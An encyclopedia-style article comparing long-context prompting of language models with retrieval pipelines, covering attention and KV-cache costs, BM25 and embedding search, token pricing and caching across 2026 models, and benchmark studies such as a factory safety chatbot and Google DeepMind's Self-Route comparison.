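# Long-context language models and retrieval pipelines as substitutes

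## Two ways of giving a language model a body of documents

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Its answers draw on the patterns that training fixed in its parameters (the billions of numbers that make up the model) and on the text in its prompt. Training cannot cover a company's internal manuals or a paper that came out last week, so for questions about such documents, somebody has to include the text in the prompt.

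There are two standard ways to give a language model a body of documents. Long-context prompting puts the whole document or collection into the prompt along with the question. A retrieval pipeline splits the documents into passages, searches them for each question and gives the model only the best matches. Researchers mostly call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Until about 2024, few collections fitted into a prompt, so retrieval was usually the only option. Many now fit, and it is an open question whether long-context prompting makes retrieval unnecessary.

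### Tokens, attention and the context window

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and companies bill for their models by the token. *The Context Window*, an explainer from February 2026, estimates that a 1,000-word email is about 1,300 tokens and a 300-page book about 100,000.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process in one call. Documents, instructions, earlier conversation, the question and the answer all take up room in it. For its Claude models, Anthropic also counts the "extended thinking" that a model writes before its answer.

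Long prompts are expensive because of attention, the operation through which the processing of one token draws on other tokens. In each layer of the network, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and values carry the content. To process token *i*, the model multiplies its query by the key of every token up to and including *i*, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values with those weights:

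$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A prompt of *n* tokens therefore takes about *n*²/2 comparisons each time the operation runs. A prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 8 million comparisons, while a prompt of a million tokens, which is 250 times as long, takes about 500 billion, or 62,500 times as many. Developers can reduce the number of comparisons, and the rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to the prompt's length, so the square of the length is a rough guide to the total computation.

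The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens follow, so the model can store them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of computing them again. In a model with 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, and vectors of 128 numbers at two bytes each, every token occupies 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes, and a million tokens occupy about 328 gigabytes. The cache doubles when the window doubles. *The Context Window* states that both computation and memory quadruple, which overstates the growth of the cache.

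A model handles a call in two phases. It first processes the prompt, whose tokens are all available from the start, so the hardware can work on many of them at once while filling the cache. The length of this phase largely determines how long a user waits for the first word. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Each step reads the stored keys and values again, so a long prompt also adds work for every token of the answer.

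Many calls begin with the same text. With prefix caching, the provider stores the processed form of that text, and later calls reuse it at a lower price. This works only for the opening of a prompt because a token's stored values depend on everything before it, so changing a word on the first page invalidates the cache for all the pages after it. In Anthropic's accounting, the reused tokens still count toward the context window.

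### From 2,048 tokens to a million

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a context window of about 1,500 words. The table's figures up to 2024 come from *The Context Window*. The last column uses that source's estimate that a 300-page book contains 100,000 tokens.

| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) | 300-page books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | late 2022 | 4,096 | 0.04 |
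| GPT-4 | early 2023 | 8,192 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | late 2023 | 128,000 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3 | early 2024 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1,050,000 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

The figure for Anthropic's current flagship comes from The News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. OpenAI's flagship accepts at most 922,000 of its 1,050,000 tokens as input, which leaves 128,000 for the answer, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). A directory is a weak source, but OpenAI's own page for the preceding model, *GPT-6 Astra*, has the same three numbers. Input and output also share the window in Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon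 With One Million-Token Context Window*.

Nearly all of the growth, a factor of about 500, came between 2020 and 2024, and the top of the range has hardly moved since. At the beginning of 2026, Google offered up to two million tokens on some Gemini models. Windows of a million tokens have become more common, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still had 400,000 in February 2026, but by the autumn Anthropic's *Models overview* listed one million for all four models in its line-up, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. The size of the window also depends on the product. Claude Opus 4.8 has a million tokens for programmers who call it directly but 500,000 in the paid chat application, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*.

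### A retrieval pipeline, step by step

Suppose a rail operator keeps sixty maintenance manuals and service bulletins, totaling 600,000 tokens. An engineer asks, "How often do we replace the door sensors on the older trains?" The manual for those trains calls the sensors "obstacle detectors" and sets a replacement interval of 36 months in section 7.4. The correct answer is 24 months, because a later bulletin changed the interval, but that bulletin refers only to "the interval in section 7.4" of the manual and doesn't mention doors or sensors.

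*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 100 studies of retrieval pipelines and describes a basic sequence of indexing, retrieval and generation. In practice, each stage consists of smaller steps.

**Chunking.** Software extracts plain text from the PDF, Word or web files and cuts it into chunks, the passages the system later searches. The operator's collection yields about 1,500 chunks of 500 tokens, each overlapping the last by 100 so that a sentence at a boundary stays whole in one of them. Short chunks match a question more precisely but omit the surrounding context, so many systems attach the document's title and date to each chunk to restore some of it. Gao and colleagues explain that one original reason for cutting up text was the models' limited context.

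The system indexes the chunks so that it can search them. For keyword search, it records which chunks contain which words. For search by meaning, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings, and the system stores these in a vector database. The embedding model is often a much smaller neural network than the one that will write the answer. The operator indexes each document once, and again only if it changes.

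**Searching.** The retriever is the component that ranks chunks by relevance to the question. For keywords, the usual method is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a chunk *c* against a question *Q*:

$$\text{BM25}(c,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|c|/\bar{L}\right)}$$

*N* is the number of chunks, *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number that contain the word *t*, and *f<sub>t</sub>* is how often *t* occurs in this chunk. |*c*| is the chunk's length, *L̄* is the average chunk length, and *k*₁ and *b* are constants, typically about 1.2 and 0.75. The logarithm gives more weight to rare words. Among 1,500 chunks, a word that occurs in 15 of them has a weight of about 4.6, while "the", which occurs in 1,490, has a weight of 0.007. Each repetition of a word adds less to the second factor, which in a chunk of average length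 is 1 for one occurrence, 1.4 for two and still under 2 for ten.

BM25 matches words, so a search for "door sensors" can pass over a section about "obstacle detectors". Search by meaning can bridge that gap. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the system compares it with each chunk's vector *c* by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

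The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Embedding search is weak at matching exact strings such as part numbers, so some pipelines also run a keyword search and merge the two lists of results. Gao and colleagues call this hybrid retrieval.

**Top-k selection and reranking.** The system keeps the *k* highest-ranked chunks, the top-k. With *k* = 10, these total 5,000 tokens, less than one percent of the collection. Often a reranking step comes first. The retriever returns perhaps fifty candidates, and a slower model rescores each one by processing it together with the question. Reranking can also change the order of the chunks in the prompt. Gao and colleagues describe moving the most relevant ones to the beginning and end.

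**Answering.** The pipeline passes the question and the selected chunks to the reader model, the language model that writes the answer. Its instructions can limit it to the chunks or let it also use what it learned in training.

For the engineer's question, a decent pipeline probably finds section 7.4 of the manual. The bulletin shares almost nothing with the question, in words or in meaning, so it may well not rank in the top ten results. Without it, the system answers "36 months", which is wrong even though the reference to the manual is correct. Gao and colleagues count such omissions among the main defects of the simplest pipelines and add that a single search with the original question may not be enough. One remedy is to use the results of the first search to run a second, in this case for "section 7.4". Another is to rewrite the question before searching. Their survey calls a system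 "modular RAG" if developers can add, replace or rearrange parts like these, for example by training a better retriever without changing the reader model.

### The same question with everything in the prompt

Long-context prompting starts from the same extracted text. The software checks that the documents' 600,000 tokens leave enough room for an answer, then joins the documents one after another, each with its title and date, and adds the question at the end. The model processes the whole prompt and generates its answer. There is no chunk size or *k* to choose and no index to maintain.

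Selection still takes place, but inside the model. While generating the number of months, the model can attend to both the manual and the bulletin. Fitting them in a million-token window doesn't guarantee that it will, and accuracy often drops as the prompt grows, so this has to be tested.

Prefix caching avoids most of the processing for a second question about the same manuals if the documents come first and the question last. For the same reason, new bulletins belong after the old ones.

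As the collection grows, the long-context prompt grows with it, but the pipeline can keep passing the same amount of text to the model. If the operator takes over a second fleet and its documentation doubles to 1.2 million tokens, the prompt no longer fits into the window of any November model in the table. The pipeline searches 3,000 chunks instead of 1,500 and still passes on 5,000 tokens. Research literatures are orders of magnitude larger. Ten thousand papers of 10,000 tokens each come to 100 million tokens, enough to fill a hundred windows of one million tokens.

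Developers also mix the two methods. Routing means deciding for each question whether to use retrieval or the full text. Gao and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the choice among data sources. In selective reading, an agent (a model that works in several steps and can operate software) searches files with simple tools and opens only the parts it needs. Compaction replaces the long history this work produces with a short summary, which keeps the context small.

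### Substitutes, complements and separable tools

Whether one method can stand in for the other is a question about value, and economics has a vocabulary for it. A substitutes for B if having A lowers the value of B. A complements B if having A raises it. Write *v* for what a user gets out of a given set of tools, with *v*(∅) for having neither. Then A and B are substitutes if

$$v(A,B)-v(A)<v(B)-v(\varnothing)$$

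and complements if the inequality runs the other way. It makes no difference which of the two one calls A.

The same two technologies can be substitutes in some cases but not in others. The figures below are invented and give the number of correct answers to 100 questions about a small collection and about a very large one.

| | 600,000 tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
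| Retrieval with a short window | 70 | 50 |
| Long window without retrieval | 75 | 21 |
| Both | 80 | 70 |
| **What retrieval adds to a short window** | **50** | **30** |
| **What retrieval adds to a long window** | **5** | **49** |

Whether a long window can replace retrieval depends on the documents. It removes nine tenths of retrieval's value for the small collection but makes retrieval more valuable for the large one, because a mediocre ranking does less harm when the pipeline can pass on a thousand chunks instead of ten.

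Replacement can also mean different things for a single question, a workload and a whole market, and a result at one level does not carry over to the next. For a single question, it means that the long prompt yields an answer at least as good as the pipeline's, which a benchmark can test directly. A workload is a stream of questions with a budget, a tolerable waiting time and documents that change. The rail operator might find that the long prompt does better on most individual questions but keep the pipeline because running a thousand long prompts a day would cost too much. Across a whole market, replacement means that companies, libraries and research groups largely stop building and buying retrieval systems. That depends on all their workloads together, including collections too large for any context window, and on rules about who may see which file.

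A separable tool is one that people can build, improve and share without improving the general language model it works with. Retrieval pipelines mostly fit this definition. For example, a university group can train a retriever for chemistry papers and publish it, and anyone can connect it to whichever model they use. The separation is imperfect because embedding models and rerankers are often language models themselves and benefit from the same research. A context window, however, is a property of the model, so lengthening it means changing the model or how its provider runs it.

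### Differential capability development

Separability matters for an approach to technology policy proposed in *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022). Governments and funders would look at a whole portfolio of technologies and ask whether changing their relative timing would reduce a particular risk. They might delay a technology that increases the risk or bring forward one that lowers it. The paper's model case is climate change, where advancing low-emission technologies early limits the harm from others. The approach requires that someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. (They use "substitute" more narrowly than above, to mean a safer replacement for a risky technology.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the concept earlier in *Superintelligence*,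 as Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge in a forum post about the preprint.

The corresponding idea in AI is differential capability development, which means advancing protective or helpful tools ahead of general capability. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this approach in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The tools it suggests accelerating include systems for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation, treaty verification and AI safety research. Forethought concedes that market forces will eventually produce many such tools, but argues that getting a protective capability even a few months sooner could matter if it then arrives before the danger it is meant to counter.

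Forethought recommends scaffolding, the software around a model that improves its performance on particular tasks, among other means. A retrieval pipeline is one example, and forecasters, fact-checkers and safety researchers all need to find things in large bodies of text. Forethought accepts that the next generation of models may make a given piece of scaffolding obsolete, but holds that the work can still be worthwhile if the gain falls in a critical period. Because of this risk, Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which calls the strategy "differential application development", favours durable investments such as good datasets over scaffolding made for one model. It cites the precedent of machine translation, where deep learning replaced the earlier generation of tools.

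Long context windows could do the same to retrieval. If retrieval stays valuable as windows grow, a foundation can fund a system that helps biosecurity analysts use their literature better without making any general model more capable. If long windows replace retrieval across the market, the analysts will get the same help when a developer releases its next general model, but everyone else will get it at the same time, along with the model's other capabilities.

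## What each approach costs

Long-context prompting sends the whole collection with every question. The rail operator would pay for 600,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,000 for a pipeline. The difference in price is usually smaller than this factor of 120 because providers discount repeated text, but the difference in computation can be larger because each token takes more work to process as the prompt gets longer.

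### Computation and memory

Write *n* for the number of tokens in the prompt, *P* for the number of parameters the model uses on each token and *L* for the number of layers. A layer runs several attention operations side by side, and *a* is the combined length of their query vectors. The number of arithmetic operations for processing the prompt, and then for generating one token of the answer, is roughly

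$$F_{\text{prompt}}(n)\approx 2Pn+2Lan^2,\qquad F_{\text{token}}(n)\approx 2P+4Lan$$

The terms with *P* arise because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The other terms come from attention. Within a layer, matching one token's queries against an earlier token's keys takes about 2*a* operations, and adding up the weighted values takes another 2*a*. The prompt contains roughly *n*²/2 pairs of tokens, which gives the quadratic term. Each new token of the answer forms only *n* pairs, so its attention term is linear in *n*.

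With *H* sets of keys and values per layer, vectors of *h* numbers and *b* bytes per number, the KV cache occupies

$$M(n)=2LHhb\,n$$

bytes. The 80-layer model whose cache takes up 328 kilobytes per token can serve as an example again. Suppose it has 70 billion parameters and *a* = 8,192.

| | 8,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens, full attention in one layer out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
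| Operations to process the prompt | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Operations per token of the answer | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 14.5 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 × 10¹¹ |
| KV cache | 2.6 GB | 164 GB | 41 GB |

The longer prompt has 62.5 times as many tokens but takes 330 times as much computation to process. The quadratic term exceeds the linear term only above *P*/(*La*), which is about 107,000 tokens here.

The last column shows the effect of hybrid attention, in which only some layers compare each token with all earlier ones. The others use a method that needs less computation, such as a sliding window over the most recent tokens or a running summary of fixed size. Several current open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, work this way. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, list Qwen 3.6 27B, where three out of four layers keep a fixed-size summary,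 and Step 3.7 Flash, where three out of four see only the last 512 tokens. MiniMax M2.7 still uses full attention in every layer. Hybrid designs shrink the quadratic term without removing it. In the example, that term now starts to dominate at about 427,000 tokens.

In sparse attention, a lightweight scoring step selects a limited number of earlier tokens, and the model runs the compute-heavy operation only on those. The cache generally stays as large as before, since any token might be selected later, and the scoring step usually still has to process every earlier token.

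### What Nvidia measured

Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia measured how much context length adds to the cost of generating text. They ran three open-weight models on H100 processors rented at $3.85 per processor-hour, using eight processors for Qwen 3 Coder Next and sixteen each for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. For each window size, they drew request lengths at random up to the maximum, had every request generate 1,024 tokens, and raised the number of simultaneous requests to find the highest output per second. Generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost more than with a 16,000-token window: 3.6 times as much on GLM, 5.6 times on Kimi and 7 times on Qwen. Repeated runs differed by at most 2 percent.

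Much of this is due to memory. A server can read the model's parameters once and use them for many users at the same time, but each user needs a separate cache. In the 80-layer example, a cache of 16,000 tokens takes up 5 gigabytes and one of 256,000 takes up 84, so the same machine can serve far fewer users at once when contexts are long.

Qwen 3 Coder Next showed the steepest increase despite its hybrid attention. This is probably because it uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters on each token, so the cache adds a lot relative to the model's other work. Belcak and colleagues processed the prompt in advance and left that step out of their measurements, which therefore understate the resources a model needs to process a long document for the first time.

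The paper also converts these ratios into prices for closed models, but this part is weaker. It assumes that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have a similar cost curve and scales their list prices down to a fifth for contexts of 16,000 tokens, though no provider sells tokens on those terms. The paper's largest reported saving is a factor of 233, for finding planted sentences in long texts, but this falls to a factor of 70 at the prices customers pay.

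### The bill for fifty papers

Suppose a research group has 50 papers of 10,000 tokens each and wants answers to 100 questions about them. The model costs $5 per million input tokens, and cached input costs a tenth of that. Sending all 500,000 tokens costs $2.50 per question, or $250 in total. With prefix caching, the group pays $2.50 for the first question and $0.25 for each of the other 99, which comes to about $27. A pipeline that retrieves 8,000 tokens per question costs 4 cents each time, or $4 in total. (The answers cost about the same either way.)

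The pipeline also has a set-up cost, *S*. Let *T* be the tokens in the collection, *r* the tokens retrieved per question, *Q* the number of questions and *p* the price per input token. Cached tokens cost a fraction *c* of that price, and storing them in the cache costs *w* times the price. Then

$$C_{\text{full}}=pT\,[\,w+c(Q-1)\,],\qquad C_{\text{pipeline}}=S+prQ$$

and the two are equal at

$$Q^{*}=\frac{S-pT(w-c)}{p\,(cT-r)}$$

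If the pipeline costs $1,000 to set up and there is no extra fee for storing text in the cache (*w* = 1), it becomes cheaper than cached full text after about 4,800 questions and cheaper than uncached full text after about 400.

The denominator matters more than the set-up cost. If *cT* is smaller than *r*, the pipeline never recovers its set-up cost, because the cached collection is cheaper per question than the retrieved passages. Those passages change with each question, so they are charged at full price. When cached input costs a tenth of the full price, this happens for any collection of fewer than 80,000 tokens.

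Unlike in the example, most providers now charge extra for writing to the cache, and some have cut the price of reading from it to well below a tenth of the input price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cache writes at 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage and twice the input price for an hour. Cache reads cost 5 percent of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5 percent on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the input price for cache writes. Google will follow on January 12, 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The table shows the cost of the same 100 questions at the list prices of late 2026, with five-minute caching for the Claude models.

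| Model | Full text, uncached | Full text, cached | Pipeline, without set-up | Questions to repay $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $250 | $27.25 | $4.00 | 4,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $400 | $14.90 | $6.40 | 27,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $200 | $12.40 | $3.20 | 14,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $25 | $2.79 | $0.08 | 41,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,000 | $111.50 | $8.00 | 1,070 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $150 | $8.93 | $2.40 | 19,600 |

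On Fable 5.2, answering a question from half a million cached tokens costs 10 cents, while answering it from 8,000 fresh tokens supplied by a retrieval pipeline costs 6.4 cents. At a saving of 3.6 cents per question, it takes about 28,000 questions to recover $1,000 spent on the pipeline. For collections under 320,000 tokens, or 32 of these papers, the pipeline saves nothing.

These figures assume that the cache never expires, which is more realistic for a busy service than for a research group. If the group asks ten questions in one sitting each day, it pays $5 to write the cache and 90 cents to read it nine times. The pipeline would cost 64 cents a day and recover its set-up cost after 190 days, or 1,900 questions, compared with 27,600 questions if the cache never expired. If the questions come hours apart, the cache expires before the next one, so caching costs $5 per question, compared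 with $4 for sending the text uncached.

The $1,000 set-up cost is also an assumption, and it mostly covers labor. A group that doesn't want to build its own pipeline can upload its papers to OpenAI's file search, which costs $2.50 per 1,000 searches and stores the first gigabyte free. If that cuts the set-up cost to $100, the pipeline pays for itself on GPT-6 Astra after about 100 questions.

### How long-context prices changed

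Providers first charged higher rates for long prompts. In May 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, Google charged $3.50 per million input tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and $7 on longer ones. Its new context caching halved the price of repeated text but added a storage fee of $4.50 per million tokens per hour. Anthropic introduced its own caching that August. When it gave Claude Sonnet 4 a million-token context window a year later, it charged $6 per million input tokens instead of $3, and $22.50 per million output tokens instead of $15, for prompts above 200,000 tokens. It applied the higher rates to the entire request, including the first 200,000 tokens.

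On March 13, 2026, Anthropic dropped the surcharge on long requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a request of 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one of 9,000. Willison noted at the time that OpenAI still charged more above 272,000 tokens on GPT-5.4, and Google above 200,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's developer service and Google Cloud both list Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 up to 200,000 tokens and $4 above that. AI Central's newsletter article *The million token models* wrongly states that the price was a flat $2. The confusion may grow because Google Cloud lists a single rate for the newer Gemini 4 models, although its price list still includes a general footnote about higher long-context rates.

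By late 2026, the three companies' pricing for long prompts had diverged. Google's Gemini 4 and most Claude models have flat rates. Anthropic's exception is the cheap Haiku 5.5, whose price rises fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. When a GPT-6 Astra prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates and raises the output rate by half for the entire request. A prompt of 271,000 tokens therefore costs $2.71, and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. Trimming a few pages from a prompt just above such a threshold saves more than any caching scheme.

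Lower cache prices have helped long-context prompting compete with retrieval more than the end of the surcharges has. With Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, cached text cost half as much as fresh text, excluding storage charges. Reading a whole collection from the cache could therefore be cheaper than retrieving 8,000 tokens only if the collection had fewer than 16,000 tokens. On Gemini 4 Neon, cached text costs a twentieth as much as fresh text, which raises that limit to 160,000 tokens.

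List prices are a poor guide to computing costs, though. Anthropic's price cut on March 13 didn't reflect a sudden doubling of its servers' efficiency. The price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon doubled the day after its introductory rate ended on November 30, 2026. A flat rate per token also can't match a cost that grows faster than the number of tokens. Under a flat rate, customers with short prompts may be subsidizing those with long ones, or the provider may be accepting a thinner margin to win business. It's impossible to tell which from the list prices. A comparison based on today's rates may not hold if prices change.

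### Waiting time and cache-augmented generation

The operation counts above give an estimate of the wait for the first word of an answer. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If eight of them run the 80-layer model at 40 percent of that speed, a prompt of 500,000 tokens takes about two minutes to process and one of 8,000 tokens takes 0.4 seconds. AI Central also puts the wait at more than two minutes for the longest prompts, but gives no source. The wait is much longer on a personal computer. Willison relays a test from January 2025 in which a small Qwen model took 350 seconds to process 120,000 tokens on an Apple M2 Ultra.

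Once the processed prompt is in the cache, most of this wait disappears, but the model still generates its answer more slowly. Belcak and colleagues found that, on a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, several models took roughly twice as long to generate each token with a long context as with a short one.

In cache-augmented generation, the operator runs the entire collection through the model once, saves the KV cache and loads it for every question. The model then processes only the question. After each answer, the software cuts the cache back to the end of the documents so it can be reused for the next question. There is no retriever, so no search can miss the relevant passage, although the model can still overlook it.

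Keeping the whole collection in a cached prompt suits small collections that rarely change. On Fable 5.2, reading a 50,000-token staff handbook from the cache costs 1 cent per question, while processing 8,000 retrieved, uncached tokens costs 6.4 cents. Retrieval also adds a source of error, so there seems to be little reason to use it here unless questions are so infrequent that the cache expires between them.

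For larger collections, storing the cache becomes the problem. The text of the fifty papers fits into about 2 megabytes, but its cache in the 80-layer model takes up 164 gigabytes. Loading that cache from disk at 10 gigabytes per second takes 16 seconds, compared with less than two for the handbook. Google charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour to store a cache for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so storing the fifty papers costs $54 a day. After 19 days, storage alone costs more than the $1,000 for the pipeline. Correcting the first paper also means processing all fifty again.

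### The "token tax" in a safety-training system

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) measured both cost and accuracy on the same questions for a chatbot that trains factory workers in machine safety. The 162 questions had expert-approved answers and covered a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm that works alongside people. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, each answered every question in three ways: with all three machines' manuals in the prompt, with passages from a search by meaning, and with passages from a keyword search. GPT-5 Pro graded the 972 answers against the expert-approved ones.

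| | All manuals in the prompt | Search by meaning | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mini | 75.9% | 67.3% | 62.3% |
| Correct, nano | 70.4% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Helpful, mini | 79.6% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Helpful, nano | 75.9% | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| Average input tokens | 247,754 | 8,399 | 8,569 |
| Average cost per question | $0.118 | $0.0045 | $0.0046 |
| Median response time | 2.8 s | 4.0 s | 3.6 s |

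Across both models, the long prompt was correct 73.1 percent of the time and search by meaning 65.4 percent. The long prompt alone was correct in 52 cases and the search alone in 27. Hamilton and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.005 for this difference, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. They count each question twice, once per model, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is, but the long prompt did better with both models.

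The claim that the choice of model matters less once all the manuals are in the prompt has weaker support. Mini led nano by 5.6 points with the long prompt and by 4.1 points across all three methods. Only the 4.1-point lead was clearly significant, but it was measured on three times as many answers.

The grading also has a flaw that affects all three methods. Some expected answers relied on information missing from the manuals' text. In those cases, GPT-5 Pro marked a model wrong for replying that the manuals gave no answer, even though that is the right reply in safety training.

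The long prompt cost 26 times as much as semantic search, a premium that Hamilton and colleagues call the token tax. This is close to a worst case, because their average cost matches the full input price for every token. All the prompts began with the same three manuals in the same order, so they were suited to prefix caching. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, as they do on OpenAI's newer models, the long prompt would cost about 1.2 cents per question, less than three times the cost of the search. Each question also concerned a single machine, so two of the three manuals were probably unnecessary. Hamilton and colleagues suggest loading only the relevant manual, or using the full text only when a search seems likely to fail.

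The study leaves out the cost of building and storing the search index, but this hardly matters because indexing the three manuals costs half a cent at the paper's embedding price of $0.02 per million tokens.

Answers took no longer with the long prompt than with retrieval, and the small differences in the long prompt's favor were not statistically significant. Processing 248,000 tokens from scratch would normally take longer than 2.8 seconds, the median time for a whole answer. OpenAI's servers may have cached the manuals between questions, which Hamilton and colleagues list as one of the possible explanations.

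Each additional correct answer cost about $1.50 at the study's prices and would cost about 10 cents with caching. A small manufacturer whose workers ask 1,000 questions a month would pay $114 more a month for the long prompt, or about $8 more with caching, and would get about 77 more correct answers if the benchmark's rates carried over. Even $114 probably buys only an hour or two of a developer's time, so maintaining a retrieval pipeline could easily cost more than the tokens it saves. Token prices don't include that maintenance, or the cost of an injury if a worker relies on a wrong answer about an emergency stop.

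## Head-to-head tests on long documents

Hamilton and colleagues' safety chatbot gave more correct answers from whole manuals than from retrieved passages, but that was a single test on three machines. Since 2023, researchers have tested both approaches with the same questions about novels, research papers, news articles and Wikipedia pages, and their conclusions conflict. In July 2024, a group at Google DeepMind reported that models gave better answers from the full text in almost all settings, while a group at Nvidia reported that retrieval gave better answers if it passed on enough chunks.

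Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their tests. Models from before 2025 and their scores are obsolete, but the design choices that biased the early comparisons still bias new ones.

Two measures come up repeatedly. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it agrees word for word with a reference answer. The F1 score gives partial credit:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "11 percent" and the model answers "about 11 percent", *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while the exact-match score is 0. Many studies average F1 scores with multiple-choice accuracy, which produces a number that can rank two methods but has no meaning by itself.

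### Documents longer than the window

In *Retrieval Meets Long Context Large Language Models* (2023), Xu, Ping and colleagues extended the context windows of two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and an Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000, and Llama's also to 32,000. They did this by rescaling the numbers that mark each token's position and training the models a little further. The models then answered questions from seven datasets, using either as much of the document as fitted in the window or the five most relevant 300-word chunks.

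| Llama 2 70B, average score | Document cut to fit | Five retrieved chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000-token window | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| 16,000-token window | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| 32,000-token window | 37.4 | 39.6 |

The 4,000-token model scored 36.0 with retrieval, almost matching the 16,000-token model's 36.8 without it. The Nvidia model scored 29.3 at 4,000 tokens with retrieval and 29.5 at 16,000 tokens without it.

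This near-tie is the average of two opposite results. Full text led by 2 points on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing, and by 6 on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on stories. The average document in these tests has 5,000 to 7,000 tokens and fits in the 16,000-token window. Retrieval led by a point on NarrativeQA, which covers books and film scripts that average 85,000 tokens. Less than a fifth of an average one fits in the window.

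The 32,000-token model also beat the 4,000-token model when both received the same five chunks, about 2,300 tokens in total. That text fit in either window, so the additional training probably accounts for part of the apparent benefit of a longer window.

Window size still affected results in 2026. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark built from full-length novels, shows no general advantage for full text because some of its problems exceed the models' context limits. But GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which have million-token windows, scored higher with full text than any model did with retrieval. The best retrieval score was 64.8 percent, from a model that could search repeatedly.

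### Full text pulls ahead

The Google DeepMind comparison, *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), used models with far larger context windows. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of a million tokens, GPT-4o 128,000 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 16,000. Seven of the nine datasets came from LongBench and had documents averaging 3,600 to 18,400 words. The other two had questions about novels of around 150,000 words. For retrieval, an embedding model called Contriever selected five 300-word chunks.

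| | Full text | Five chunks | Gap, nine datasets | Gap, seven LongBench datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 32.6 | 16.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.1 | 30.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The gaps for Gemini and GPT-4o are smaller in the paper's text than in its results table because the table averages all nine datasets, while the text leaves out the two on novels without saying so. Both sets of figures are correct. Including the novels adds almost 5 points to Gemini's gap, because the five retrieved chunks make up only about 1 percent of a novel. GPT-3.5 Turbo could fit only a small part of each novel in its context window, and it did better with retrieval on both datasets.

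Long-context models and retrieval pipelines gave identical answers to 63 percent of the questions, including some identical wrong answers. The Google DeepMind group therefore proposed Self-Route, which tries retrieval first and loads the full text only if the model labels the question unanswerable.

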